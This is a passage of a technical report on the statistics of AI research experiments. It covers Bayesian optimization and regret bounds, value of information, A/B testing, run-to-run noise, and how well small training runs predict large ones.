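A Gaussian process handles settings on a continuous scale, such as a learning rate. It is a probability distribution over curves or surfaces, and it assumes that nearby settings tend to have similar scores. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar. After each run, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones. Bayesian optimization fits such a model, uses it to choose the next run, and refits it with the result. One common rule picks the setting with the highest value of the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty, so it tries settings with high predicted scores as well as uncertain ones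 that could score high.

In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), Srinivas and colleagues connect this kind of search to the information measures of the earlier sections. The information that a set of runs gives about the surface is:

information = ½ × log |I + K/σ²|

Here K is the matrix of prior covariances between the true scores at the tested settings, I is the identity matrix, and the bars denote the determinant. For a single run, the formula reduces to ½ log(1 + S/N). If S equals N, two runs at unrelated settings give 1 bit in total, but two runs at settings that always have the same score give only 0.79 bits, because the second partly repeats the first.

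Let γ be the most information that any T runs could give. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret after T runs is at most about √(T × β × γ), where β is a factor that grows slowly. The rule picks a poor setting only when the model is uncertain about it, and then the run is informative. Since the total information is limited, so is the number of such mistakes. γ grows roughly in proportion to K for K unrelated candidates, and in proportion to d for a linear bandit. For very smooth surfaces, it grows only as a power of log T.

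*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017), by Scarlett and colleagues, shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case. According to the summary of their results in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the total regret for very smooth surfaces with d settings must grow at least as fast as √(T × (log T)^(d/2)), which matches the earlier guarantee except for the power of the logarithm. For rougher surfaces, with a smoothness of ν, it must grow at least as fast as T^((ν + d)/(2ν + d)). At that rate, a team needs 2^(2 + d/ν) times as many runs to halve the average shortfall per run. With ν = 2.5, a common choice, that is about 5 times as many for one setting, 16 for five and 64 for ten. A factor of 4 in each case comes from the (σ/Δ)² law, and the rest comes from searching a larger space. Shared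 structure removes the dependence on the number of candidates, but a search over many settings can still take a very large number of runs unless only a few of those settings matter.

### Settling for a good candidate

Trying to identify the single best candidate can waste most of a budget. If the top two differ by only 0.05σ, the bound for telling them apart is about 8,500 runs, even though choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

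When there are too many candidates to try, a team can aim for one in the top few percent. If it picks n at random, the probability that at least one is in the top fraction p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including one from the top 10%, it needs 29 candidates. It needs 59 for the top 5% and 299 for the top 1%. These numbers are the same whether there are a thousand candidates or a billion.

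A team must draw enough candidates to include a good one, then run them enough times to identify it. *Hyperband* (2016) analyzes both steps. The number of candidates needed to get one within Δ of the best grows as 1/Δ^β, where β is higher when good candidates are rarer. If β is 2, halving Δ requires four times as many candidates. If every candidate gets the same number of runs, each also needs four times as many, so the total number of runs rises 16-fold. Successive halving needs only a little more than four times as many runs in total, because it drops most candidates after a few runs.

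How much a team loses by settling for a good candidate depends on how much better the best ones are. If a few ideas are far better than all the others, a case the next section considers, a candidate in the top 5% may be a poor substitute.

### Measured gains over random search

Most measurements of these methods come from tuning hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a team chooses before training. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that choosing settings at random often works better than trying every combination on a grid, because usually only a few settings matter. If only one of two settings matters, nine runs on a three-by-three grid test just three values of it, while nine random runs test nine. Random search has been a standard baseline ever since.

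A 2020 competition tested how far other methods could beat random search. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* that 65 teams submitted programs that tuned small models on problems the teams had not seen. Each program could try 128 settings per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. Sixty-one teams beat random search, and the top 20 all used a model of the scores to choose their runs. Random search would have needed about 15,500 runs to match the winner's score, 121 times as many as the winner used.

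This is much more than the few-fold gain possible with unrelated candidates of equal gap, because the programs could learn from each run about similar settings. The factor also depends heavily on the target score, since near the top of the scale random search needs thousands of extra runs to improve slightly. The winner scored 93.5 out of 100, and random search with the same 128 runs scored 75.8. Competent methods were much closer to one another. Without any adjustment, TuRBO, a free program that concentrates its search around good settings it has already found, matched random search with 21.5 times as many runs, so the winner's advantage over it was less than sixfold. A simple combination of TuRBO and another free program raised that factor to 94, which closed most of the remaining gap.

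Newer studies use language models in the search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 24 hours on one chip to improve a language model of about 50 million parameters, with each run training for five minutes. The score was bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, and it started at about 0.991. The methods included TPE, a standard optimizer that models which settings tend to give good results, and Centaur, the study's own hybrid, which lets a language model override some of a conventional optimizer's suggestions.

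| Method | Best score (average of three searches) | Runs that failed for lack of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE improved the score about four times as much as random search did, partly because it learned to avoid settings that ran out of memory. The language model working alone only matched TPE, even though it could change the code as well as the settings. Centaur's lead over TPE is large enough, relative to the variation between searches, for three searches of each to be informative. But with a much smaller language model, Centaur scored 0.9763, only 0.0005 better than TPE. Given the variation measured in the study, telling those two apart with a 5% error would take about 42 searches of each.

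Language models seem to help mainly by supplying a better prior. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematical functions disguised so that the model's general knowledge was useless. An agent that could use a Gaussian process did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization, while some methods that relied on the language model's own proposals did worse than random search. When the agents tuned neural networks and had information about what the settings meant, their early results were better than those of ordinary Bayesian optimization, but the final results were very similar. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that, on tabular data, the language model's apparent advantage came from the sensible default settings it started with.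 Conventional search from the same defaults caught up within a few runs and then did better.

The broadest recent comparison is more favorable to language models. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same starting results and the same number of further evaluations, from 25 to 200 depending on the task. The agent used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could write its own analysis programs. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding good settings early and for a better final result.

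| Tasks | Language-model agent | Gaussian-process optimization | TuRBO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.592 | 0.216 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.273 |
| Database settings | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.660 | 0.219 |
| Chip layout | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.438 | 0.106 |

Much of the agent's advantage on practical tasks came from seeing the names of the task and the settings it was tuning. On six such tasks, its average score was 0.595 with the names and 0.465 when Chen and colleagues hid them. The agent also mattered most at the start of the search. In another test, an agent that started the search and then let TuRBO finish it scored 0.570, the same as an agent that ran the whole search, while TuRBO alone scored 0.475.

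A stronger model made little difference. Across five tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591, compared with 0.584 for the much cheaper DeepSeek model and 0.493 for Gaussian-process optimization. Astra beat the Gaussian process on all five tasks, but about 60% of its lead in the average came from one task, designing molecules. These scores do not convert directly into a number of runs saved.

Results from more open-ended research are harder to interpret. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) let two language-model agents choose video features, network designs and training settings for detecting collisions in dashcam footage. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choice. But Li started counting only after the last software bug was fixed, when the agents had already completed more than 7,000 experiments.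 The random search started from nothing, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the agents chose.

*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) compares research systems that use the same language model but organize the search differently, and it counts experiments from the start. With Claude Opus 5, four of the systems cut a model's training time to 270 seconds, after 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. That is an eightfold range between search procedures, but each figure comes from one recorded search, so luck may explain much of the difference. More elaborate procedures did not reliably do better. Across all the tasks, a simple search that tried one change after another ranked second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6.

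## What information is worth to a decision

The value of information, unlike its size in bits, depends on the decision a team faces. Suppose a team is deciding whether to adopt a change to its training recipe. Adopting it gains 10 units of value if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't, while keeping the current recipe gives 0. The change works with probability 0.3, so adopting it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 on average, and a team that knows nothing more should keep the current recipe.

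If the team knew in advance whether the change works, it would adopt it only in that case and would gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. The improvement from 0 to 3 is the expected value of perfect information. A real test is sometimes wrong, and the average improvement it brings is the expected value of sample information. If a test is right 80% of the time and the team adopts the change only when the result is positive, the team gains 10 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and loses 5 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The test is therefore worth 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.7.

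| Test gives the right answer | Value | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 3 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 53% | 0 | 0.002 |

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out both quantities in 1961. For any set of actions, with H the hypothesis and D the result, they are:

perfect information = average over H of (best payoff if H is known) − best average payoff with no information

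sample information = average over D of (best average payoff after seeing D) − best average payoff with no information

Perfect information is always worth at least as much as sample information. After a test, the team must choose one action to cover all the hypotheses that are still possible, while someone who knows the truth can choose the best action for each. The value of perfect information is therefore an upper limit on the value of any experiment or series of experiments. In the example, a team that would have to spend more than 3 on testing shouldn't test at all.

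The cap depends on how likely the team already thinks the change is to work. It peaks at 3.33 when that chance is one in three, because adopting the change then breaks even on average. If the team has good reason to put the chance at 1%, no experiment can be worth more than 0.1. The cap also covers only the actions on the list. A run that leads the team to a better change can be worth more, because it adds an option the calculation left out.

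### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The test that is right 53% of the time is slightly informative but has no value for this decision. Adopting the change is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above one in three, and a positive result raises that chance from 30% to just under 33%, so the team would leave the recipe alone whatever the result. The same is true of any test that is right less than about 54% of the time, unless it is wrong so often that the team could benefit from doing the opposite of what it indicates.

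Two independent runs of the 53% test are together worth about 0.07, because if both are positive, the chance that the change helps rises to 35% and the team adopts it. One run alone is worth nothing, so a team that valued only the next run would never start.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Under their conditions, the value of information starts out flat as its amount increases from zero, so it must show increasing returns at first if it is ever to be worth anything. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the conditions:

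- There are finitely many hypotheses and finitely many possible results.
- The probabilities of the results change smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero.
- With almost no information, the best action after any result is close to the one best action with none.

The third condition fails if the team starts out undecided. If the change has exactly a one-in-three chance of working, even a 51% test can change the decision, and it is worth 0.07. The condition also fails if a weak test occasionally gives conclusive proof. If a working change produces unmistakable evidence 1% of the time and a useless one never does, the test is worth 0.03, even though it nearly always finds nothing.

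Chade and Schlee also show that if a small amount of information costs something and is worth almost nothing, measuring it in different units cannot make it worth buying. But the units do affect the shape of the curve relating the value of information to its amount. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds a natural measure of the amount of information for which returns always diminish.

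The flat start can also appear when results are scores with normally distributed noise. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for a firm that can try an innovation on n business units before deciding whether to adopt it:

value = s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)], where θ = s²/(s² + σ²/n) and m = M/s

M and s are the mean and standard deviation of the innovation's effect under the prior, σ is the noise for one unit, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In their example, the firm expects the innovation to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise is 30 points. A trial on 10 units is worth 0.01% of revenue, one on 40 units 0.14%, and one on 160 units 0.31%, compared with 0.42% for perfect information. Quadrupling the trial from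 10 units to 40 multiplies its value by about ten, and quadrupling it again to 160 roughly doubles it.

The formula can also give the best size for an experiment. If a trial on 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the firm should use 110 units, for an average profit of 0.16% of revenue. A standard calculation, designed to detect a 2.5% improvement reliably, gives 890 units. If the firm ran a trial of that size and applied the usual 5% significance test, it would lose 0.54% on average. With other numbers, the standard calculation could give too few units, because it ignores both the prior and the cost.

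### When one experiment is better for every decision

The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that experiment A is at least as valuable as experiment B, for every prior and every set of payoffs, exactly when someone could imitate B by adding noise to A's results (Paxton, 2026, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*). Anyone with A's results can then follow any strategy that B's results would have allowed.

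The 80% test beats the 60% test in this sense, because flipping a third of the 80% test's answers at random produces a test that is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. Similarly, a score is at least as good as a win-or-loss verdict based on it, and ten seeds are at least as good as five of the same ten.

In many other comparisons, which test is better depends on the decision. Suppose an alternative to the 80% test detects only half of the changes that work but never gives a false positive. The table compares the two tests for the original decision and for one in which adopting a useless change loses 50 instead of 5.

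| Test | Information (bits) | Value if a mistake costs 5 | Value if a mistake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Detects half, no false positives | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 80% test is worth more when mistakes do little harm, even though it gives fewer bits. If mistakes do a lot of harm, the test is worthless because one positive result from it isn't convincing enough to act on.

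Blackwell's ordering can't rank most pairs of runs, because different runs usually test different things. Adding noise to a result about a new optimizer can't turn it into a result about a data filter. The ordering is mainly useful for comparing better and worse versions of the same experiment. To choose between different experiments, a team has to specify what decision it is trying to make.

### From bits to payoff

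Although bits don't determine value, they do limit it if payoffs are bounded. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and let I be the expected information gain in nats, the natural units of information (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Then:

gain from the experiment ≤ R × √(I/2)

The proof compares the team's beliefs before and after each result. An action's average payoff can't change by more than R × √(d/2), where d measures how far the result moved those beliefs. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) uses this inequality for a related purpose. The average of d over all results is I. Since the square root flattens as d grows, the average change is at most R × √(I/2), so the team can't gain more than that by switching actions.

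The bound is often loose. Payoffs in the adoption example run from −5 to 10, so R is 15 and the bound for the 80% test is 4.3. The test is actually worth 1.7, and even perfect information would be worth only 3. But the bound is almost exact when a team chooses between two recipes that are equally likely to be better, and the payoff is 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. A 60% test raises that team's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1, and the bound is 0.1003.

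Because the limit on the gain in payoff grows with the square root of the information, getting twice as much information from the same runs raises that limit by only 41%. Combined with the earlier limit on bits per run, this also limits how much payoff a given number of runs can add. If 40% of yes-or-no results are wrong, each run carries at most 0.029 bits, and n runs can gain at most about 0.1 × √n of the payoff range. Gaining half the range therefore takes at least 25 runs, however well the experimenter chooses them.

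The upper limit on the value of information is high even for small amounts. A hundredth of a bit could be worth up to 6% of the payoff range, so a team can't dismiss a run just because it provides little information.

### Only uncertainty about the best action counts

A team choosing between two recipes might consider a billion accounts of how training works, which have about 30 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. But the team's uncertainty about which recipe is better is at most 1 bit. Russo and Van Roy prove that this smaller number can limit how much a team loses while it learns.

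They study Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Before each run, the team draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the probabilities with the result. Their bound on the regret, or total shortfall, is:

average regret after T runs ≤ √(Γ × H(A*) × T)

H(A*) is the entropy, in nats, of the identity of the best action. Γ is a limit on the information ratio, which is the square of a run's expected shortfall divided by the information the run is expected to give about the best action. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly a loss per bit. If the ratio is small, the argument used for Gaussian processes applies again, because a run with a large expected shortfall must be informative, and the team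 can't learn more than H(A*) in total.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, Γ is at most K/2 for K unrelated candidates. It is at most d/2 when each candidate's average score is a sum of contributions from d features, and at most ½ when every run reveals how all the candidates would have scored. The table shows how many runs guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.1 per run with 1,024 candidates. It covers a team that starts with no idea which candidate is best and a team whose good judgment has already reduced the entropy of the best candidate to 1 bit.

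| How the candidates are related | Runs with 10 bits of entropy | Runs with 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 355,000 | 35,500 |
| Ten features that add up | 3,470 | 347 |
| Every run reveals all the scores | 347 | 35 |

Thompson sampling can do much better than these guarantees. As the table shows, the guaranteed number of runs is proportional to the entropy of the best action, so prior judgment that removes nine-tenths of that entropy also cuts the guaranteed number of runs by nine-tenths. The number of hypotheses matters only through this entropy. A huge hypothesis space is therefore much less of a problem if most of the hypotheses recommend the same few actions.

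Having many hypotheses remains a problem if each recommends a different action and the actions reveal little about one another. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof that, with K unrelated actions and T trials, every method's worst-case regret (the reward lost by not always taking the best action) grows at least in proportion to √(K × T). Their own formula gives an upper limit on Thompson sampling's regret. They knew of no general result giving the minimum regret for a given prior, so the formula doesn't show how well the best possible method could do.

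Even the entropy of the best action can overstate the difficulty when many recipes are nearly tied, so satisficing Thompson sampling looks for an action that is good enough. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends Russo and Van Roy's approach to very large sets of actions. It obtains a nearly optimal guarantee when each candidate's performance is the sum of contributions from its features.

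### Many small tests or a few large ones

The link between bits and payoff gives no useful limit when a few ideas are worth far more than all the others. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how a firm should test its ideas in that case. The firm has ideas of unknown quality and a fixed number of users to test them on. A test with n users measures an idea's quality with normally distributed noise of variance σ²/n. The firm runs all its tests at once, then adopts every idea whose expected quality, given its test result, is positive. Its total gain is the sum of the gains from the adopted ideas.

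The best plan depends on how quickly very good ideas become rarer as quality rises. Suppose the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x^α for large x. In an earlier version of the paper, *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) show that the dividing line is α = 3, and give a rough argument for it:

1. A firm that runs small tests should adopt only ideas whose results are far above the noise. It will then find nearly every idea whose quality is above some multiple of σ/√n, such as seven times.
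2. The average value of those ideas is the integral of x × x^−(α+1) from 7σ/√n upward, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).
3. If α is below 3, this power is less than 1, so each additional user in a test adds less than the one before. The firm should spread its users over more ideas.
4. If α is above 3, the power is greater than 1. Very small tests are then nearly worthless, as in Radner and Stiglitz's result, and the firm should concentrate its users on fewer ideas.

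If α is 2, for example, a test with a quarter of the users yields half as much value. The firm can run four times as many tests, so its total gain doubles. If α is 4, the smaller test yields an eighth as much value, and the total gain halves.

Azevedo and colleagues applied the model to 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest effect was 1.525%, about 24 times the standard deviation. They estimated α at 1.15, far below the dividing line. By their estimates, a test with 1 million users would have had 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the total gain by about 18%.

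A few faulty tests could create the same pattern, so the researchers removed tests that showed signs of technical problems. The estimate of α also depended on the measure of quality, ranging from 0.84 to 1.32 for four short-term measures but reaching about 4 for two measures of long-term use. Bing's engineers consider long-term use more important, although effects on it are much harder to detect. A firm that judged ideas by long-term use would have reason to keep its tests large.

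### What carries over to AI research

In AI research too, the best size for a test depends on how unequal the ideas are. If most of a laboratory's progress comes from a few large improvements, it should test many ideas roughly and put little effort into measuring small improvements. But the laboratory would have to estimate α from its own past results. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing to other settings.

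Foresight is also more valuable when ideas differ greatly in value. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. Someone who had picked out those ideas beforehand would have gained about 37 times as much per test as the average. Bing's experimenters could not do this. They delayed a change to the way Bing displayed ads for months, though it took one engineer only a few days and was worth over $100 million a year, according to a textbook chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*.

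Other parts of the model fit AI research less well. The model assumes that Bing can adopt every good idea and roughly add up the gains. A training recipe may have room for only one of several rival optimizers, and changes that help separately may not help together. The model also assumes a ready supply of ideas. Cutting Bing's tests to 1 million users each would have made room for about 20 times as many tests, but the researchers estimated that in some areas early screening was removing only about 20% of ideas, which left few to fill the extra tests. Finally, the model assumes that all tests launch at once, but an AI team can run them in stages and use successive halving.

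The most important difference is that making an AI experiment smaller can change what it measures. A Bing test with fewer users estimates the same effect with more noise. An AI team can also shrink a test by using fewer seeds, but only down to one run per candidate. To go further, it has to train a smaller model or train for less time, and a change that helps in the smaller run may not help at full scale.

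## How noisy AI training experiments are, and how well small runs predict large ones

Researchers have measured how noisy training runs are and how well small runs predict large ones. A team has to know both about its own runs to turn the bounds in the earlier sections into numbers of real runs.

### How much the same recipe varies

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared noise with the size of published improvements. They trained models on five tasks, such as classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews, and varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. The split between training and test examples caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. Published improvements on such tasks averaged about twice the standard deviation of the total noise.

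If a new method really is ahead by two standard deviations, one run of each method puts them in the right order 92% of the time. At one standard deviation, this falls to 76%. Published gains also tend to overstate the true ones, because a lucky run is more likely to be published.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a cautious rule that accepts a method only if it wins a single comparison by at least the typical published gain. The rule missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements and still accepted about 10% of useless methods. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold raised the share of improvements missed to about 90%, because most real improvements were smaller than the threshold. They calculate that a team needs 29 runs of each method to reliably detect that one would beat the other in three comparisons out of four, a gap of slightly less than one standard deviation.

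Repeating only part of the procedure can give false confidence. Researchers often tune a method's settings once and then rerun it with new initial weights. In these experiments, a hundred such reruns estimated a method's performance no better than two complete repetitions that included the tuning, because all the reruns used the same settings, which could have been unusually good or bad by chance.

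*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats in the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates 0.0036 nats for other small language models. If a new recipe lowers the loss by 0.004 nats, picking the better of the old and new recipes with a 5% chance of error takes about 22 runs of each when the standard deviation is 0.008 nats, but only 5 when it is 0.0036. A team therefore has to know its own noise level to work out how many runs it needs.

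Benchmark accuracy is often less stable than loss. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between runs of billion-parameter models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, found that the variation between training runs was about twice the error usually quoted, which covers only the choice of test questions.

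Training runs for larger models are too expensive to repeat often. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used over a trillion tokens in total, so most of the results come from single runs. For one important setup, the researchers trained three pairs of models with different seeds. The model trained with the new method was better at recalling text word for word in two pairs and worse in the third.

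### How often small runs pick the right recipe

Magnusson and colleagues carried out the largest public test of whether small runs rank training data as large ones do. They trained models on 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

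The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at a billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. It did for about 80% of pairs when the small models had 150 million parameters. Since training used 100 tokens per parameter, a run at that size needed about 2% of the computation of a large one.

Some of the remaining 20% may come from noise in the large runs rather than a real change in the ranking. Magnusson and colleagues could not reliably separate the two, although the recipes' performance curves often crossed as the models grew. Prediction accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the large runs' computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were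 hardly better than chance until the large runs were well under way.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point to a flaw in how teams usually set up such tests. Researchers train every recipe with the same settings to make the comparison fair. But before a large run, a team tunes the settings to the chosen data, so the small test should predict how well each recipe does after tuning. In one comparison, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of a well-known dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

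Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A simplified formula for a single training step shows why this could help:

change in test loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data move the model in the direction that improves its test score, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. When η is small, a determines which dataset looks better. At ordinary learning rates, the second term, which depends on the particular model and settings, can outweigh the first.

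Wang and colleagues tested this with 23 recipes and more than 20,000 training runs. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when unrelated. The correlation between small models and tuned larger ones was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with low rates, which required no extra compute per run. A recipe chosen with the standard method could give the larger model a loss more than 0.25 above the best recipe's, about 30 times the seed noise in the 300-million-parameter model above. The largest models in the study had a billion parameters and saw each training example only once, so the benefit of low rates may not carry over to much larger runs or to repeated data.

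When training data is repeated, a small change in model size can reverse a ranking. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions did better by 0.139 nats, far more than typical seed noise. Running more seeds at 35 million parameters could not have revealed the reversal.

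A result can also be highly repeatable at one model size without predicting the result at another. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether language models could learn the direction of cause and effect in simulated worlds. Among models with 25 million parameters, effects in individual worlds had a correlation of 0.87 between seeds. Between 25 million and a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.08. Of 17 worlds in which one kind of training data led the small model to the wrong direction, the large model got only 6 wrong, about as many as expected by chance. The overall effect still carried over, since that kind of data caused more such errors than the control data at both sizes.

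### What a better proxy is worth

The gain from choosing with a proxy depends on how well the proxy's scores match true quality and on how many candidates the team tests. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ. A candidate whose proxy score is x standard deviations above average is then expected to be ρ × x standard deviations above average in true quality. If a team tests n candidates and picks the one with the top score, its expected gain over an average candidate is:

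gain = ρ × s × m(n)

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

m(n) grows very slowly. Let M be the largest of the n draws. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all the draws, and each of those terms has an average of e^(t²/2). Since e^(t × m(n)) can't exceed the average of e^(tM), it is at most n × e^(t²/2), so m(n) ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. Setting t to √(2 ln n) gives the tightest limit:

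m(n) ≤ √(2 ln n)

The share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly gives an estimate of its correlation with true quality, ρ. For normal distributions, that share is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the 80% in DataDecide corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81. The last three columns of the table give the expected gain in standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidates | m(n) | √(2 ln n) | Gain if ρ = 0.5 (67% of pairs right) | Gain if ρ = 0.8 (80% right) | Gain if ρ = 0.95 (90% right) |
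|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.08 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 2.43 | 3.89 | 4.62 |

Choosing from 100 candidates using a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 gives a larger gain than choosing from 10,000 using one with a correlation of 0.5. The weaker proxy would need about 19,000 candidates to match the stronger one. As a rough rule, multiplying the correlation by c has the same effect as raising the number of candidates to the power c². Increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 is equivalent to having about 4.6 times as many candidates for a team that starts with 100, and over 200 times as many for one that starts with a million.

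By the same formula, if small runs already have a correlation of 0.81 with large ones, a perfect proxy would raise the expected gain from the same candidates by only 24%. A team with 25 recipes would get the same improvement by keeping its imperfect proxy and testing about 80. The tiny learning rate in Wang and colleagues' experiments gives a similar improvement. Raising the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.92 with 23 recipes adds as much as testing about 63 recipes with the old method.

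Noise and changes of ranking with scale both lower the correlation. If each candidate gets k small runs with different seeds:

ρ = ρ₀ × √(S / (S + N/k))

S is the variance of the candidates' true quality at small scale, N is the noise variance of one run, and ρ₀ is the correlation the proxy would have without noise. More seeds move ρ toward ρ₀ but never past it. Suppose a team has enough compute for 400 small runs, S equals N and ρ₀ is 0.9. Testing 400 candidates once each gives an expected gain of 1.89 standard deviations. Testing 200 candidates twice or 100 four times gives 2.02, and testing 25 candidates 16 times gives 1.72. The split between candidates and seeds therefore makes little difference over a wide range, even without using successive halving to drop weak candidates early.

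These numbers change if a few ideas are far better than the rest, as on Bing. If the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x², the quality of the best of n ideas grows in proportion to √n instead of √(2 ln n). Testing a hundred times as many ideas then makes the best one about ten times as good, so extra ideas are worth much more than in the table.

### The lesson from drug discovery

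In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used a similar model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools greatly improved. Reading DNA became over a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold in the two decades before 2012.

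In Scannell and Bosley's model, researchers test many compounds with a proxy, such as an experiment on cells or animals, and develop those that score above a threshold. The model gives the share of chosen compounds that would succeed in people. When successes are rare in the model, raising the proxy's correlation with the human result by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many compounds, and sometimes offsets a hundredfold difference in the number tested. If the correlation is very low, testing several orders of magnitude more compounds hardly helps.

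Adding more tests was a poor substitute for using a good one. In one example, a tenth of the compounds were good and each test passed the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome found one good compound for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7 each, finding one took 33 compounds, and with three at 0.6 it took 70. Both combinations also let through a larger share of failures. A second test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little to do with the final outcome. Similarly, two small-model benchmarks may give matching results that both fail to predict how a large model performs.

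Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research slowed partly because, once an accurate animal model has led to good treatments for a disease, researchers move on to diseases with less accurate models. They present this as a hypothesis, and it's hard to test because drug companies rarely learn how the compounds they rejected would have worked in people. AI researchers can check how well small runs predict large ones by also training large models on the recipes that did worse in small runs, as Magnusson and colleagues did, but only at scales they can afford.

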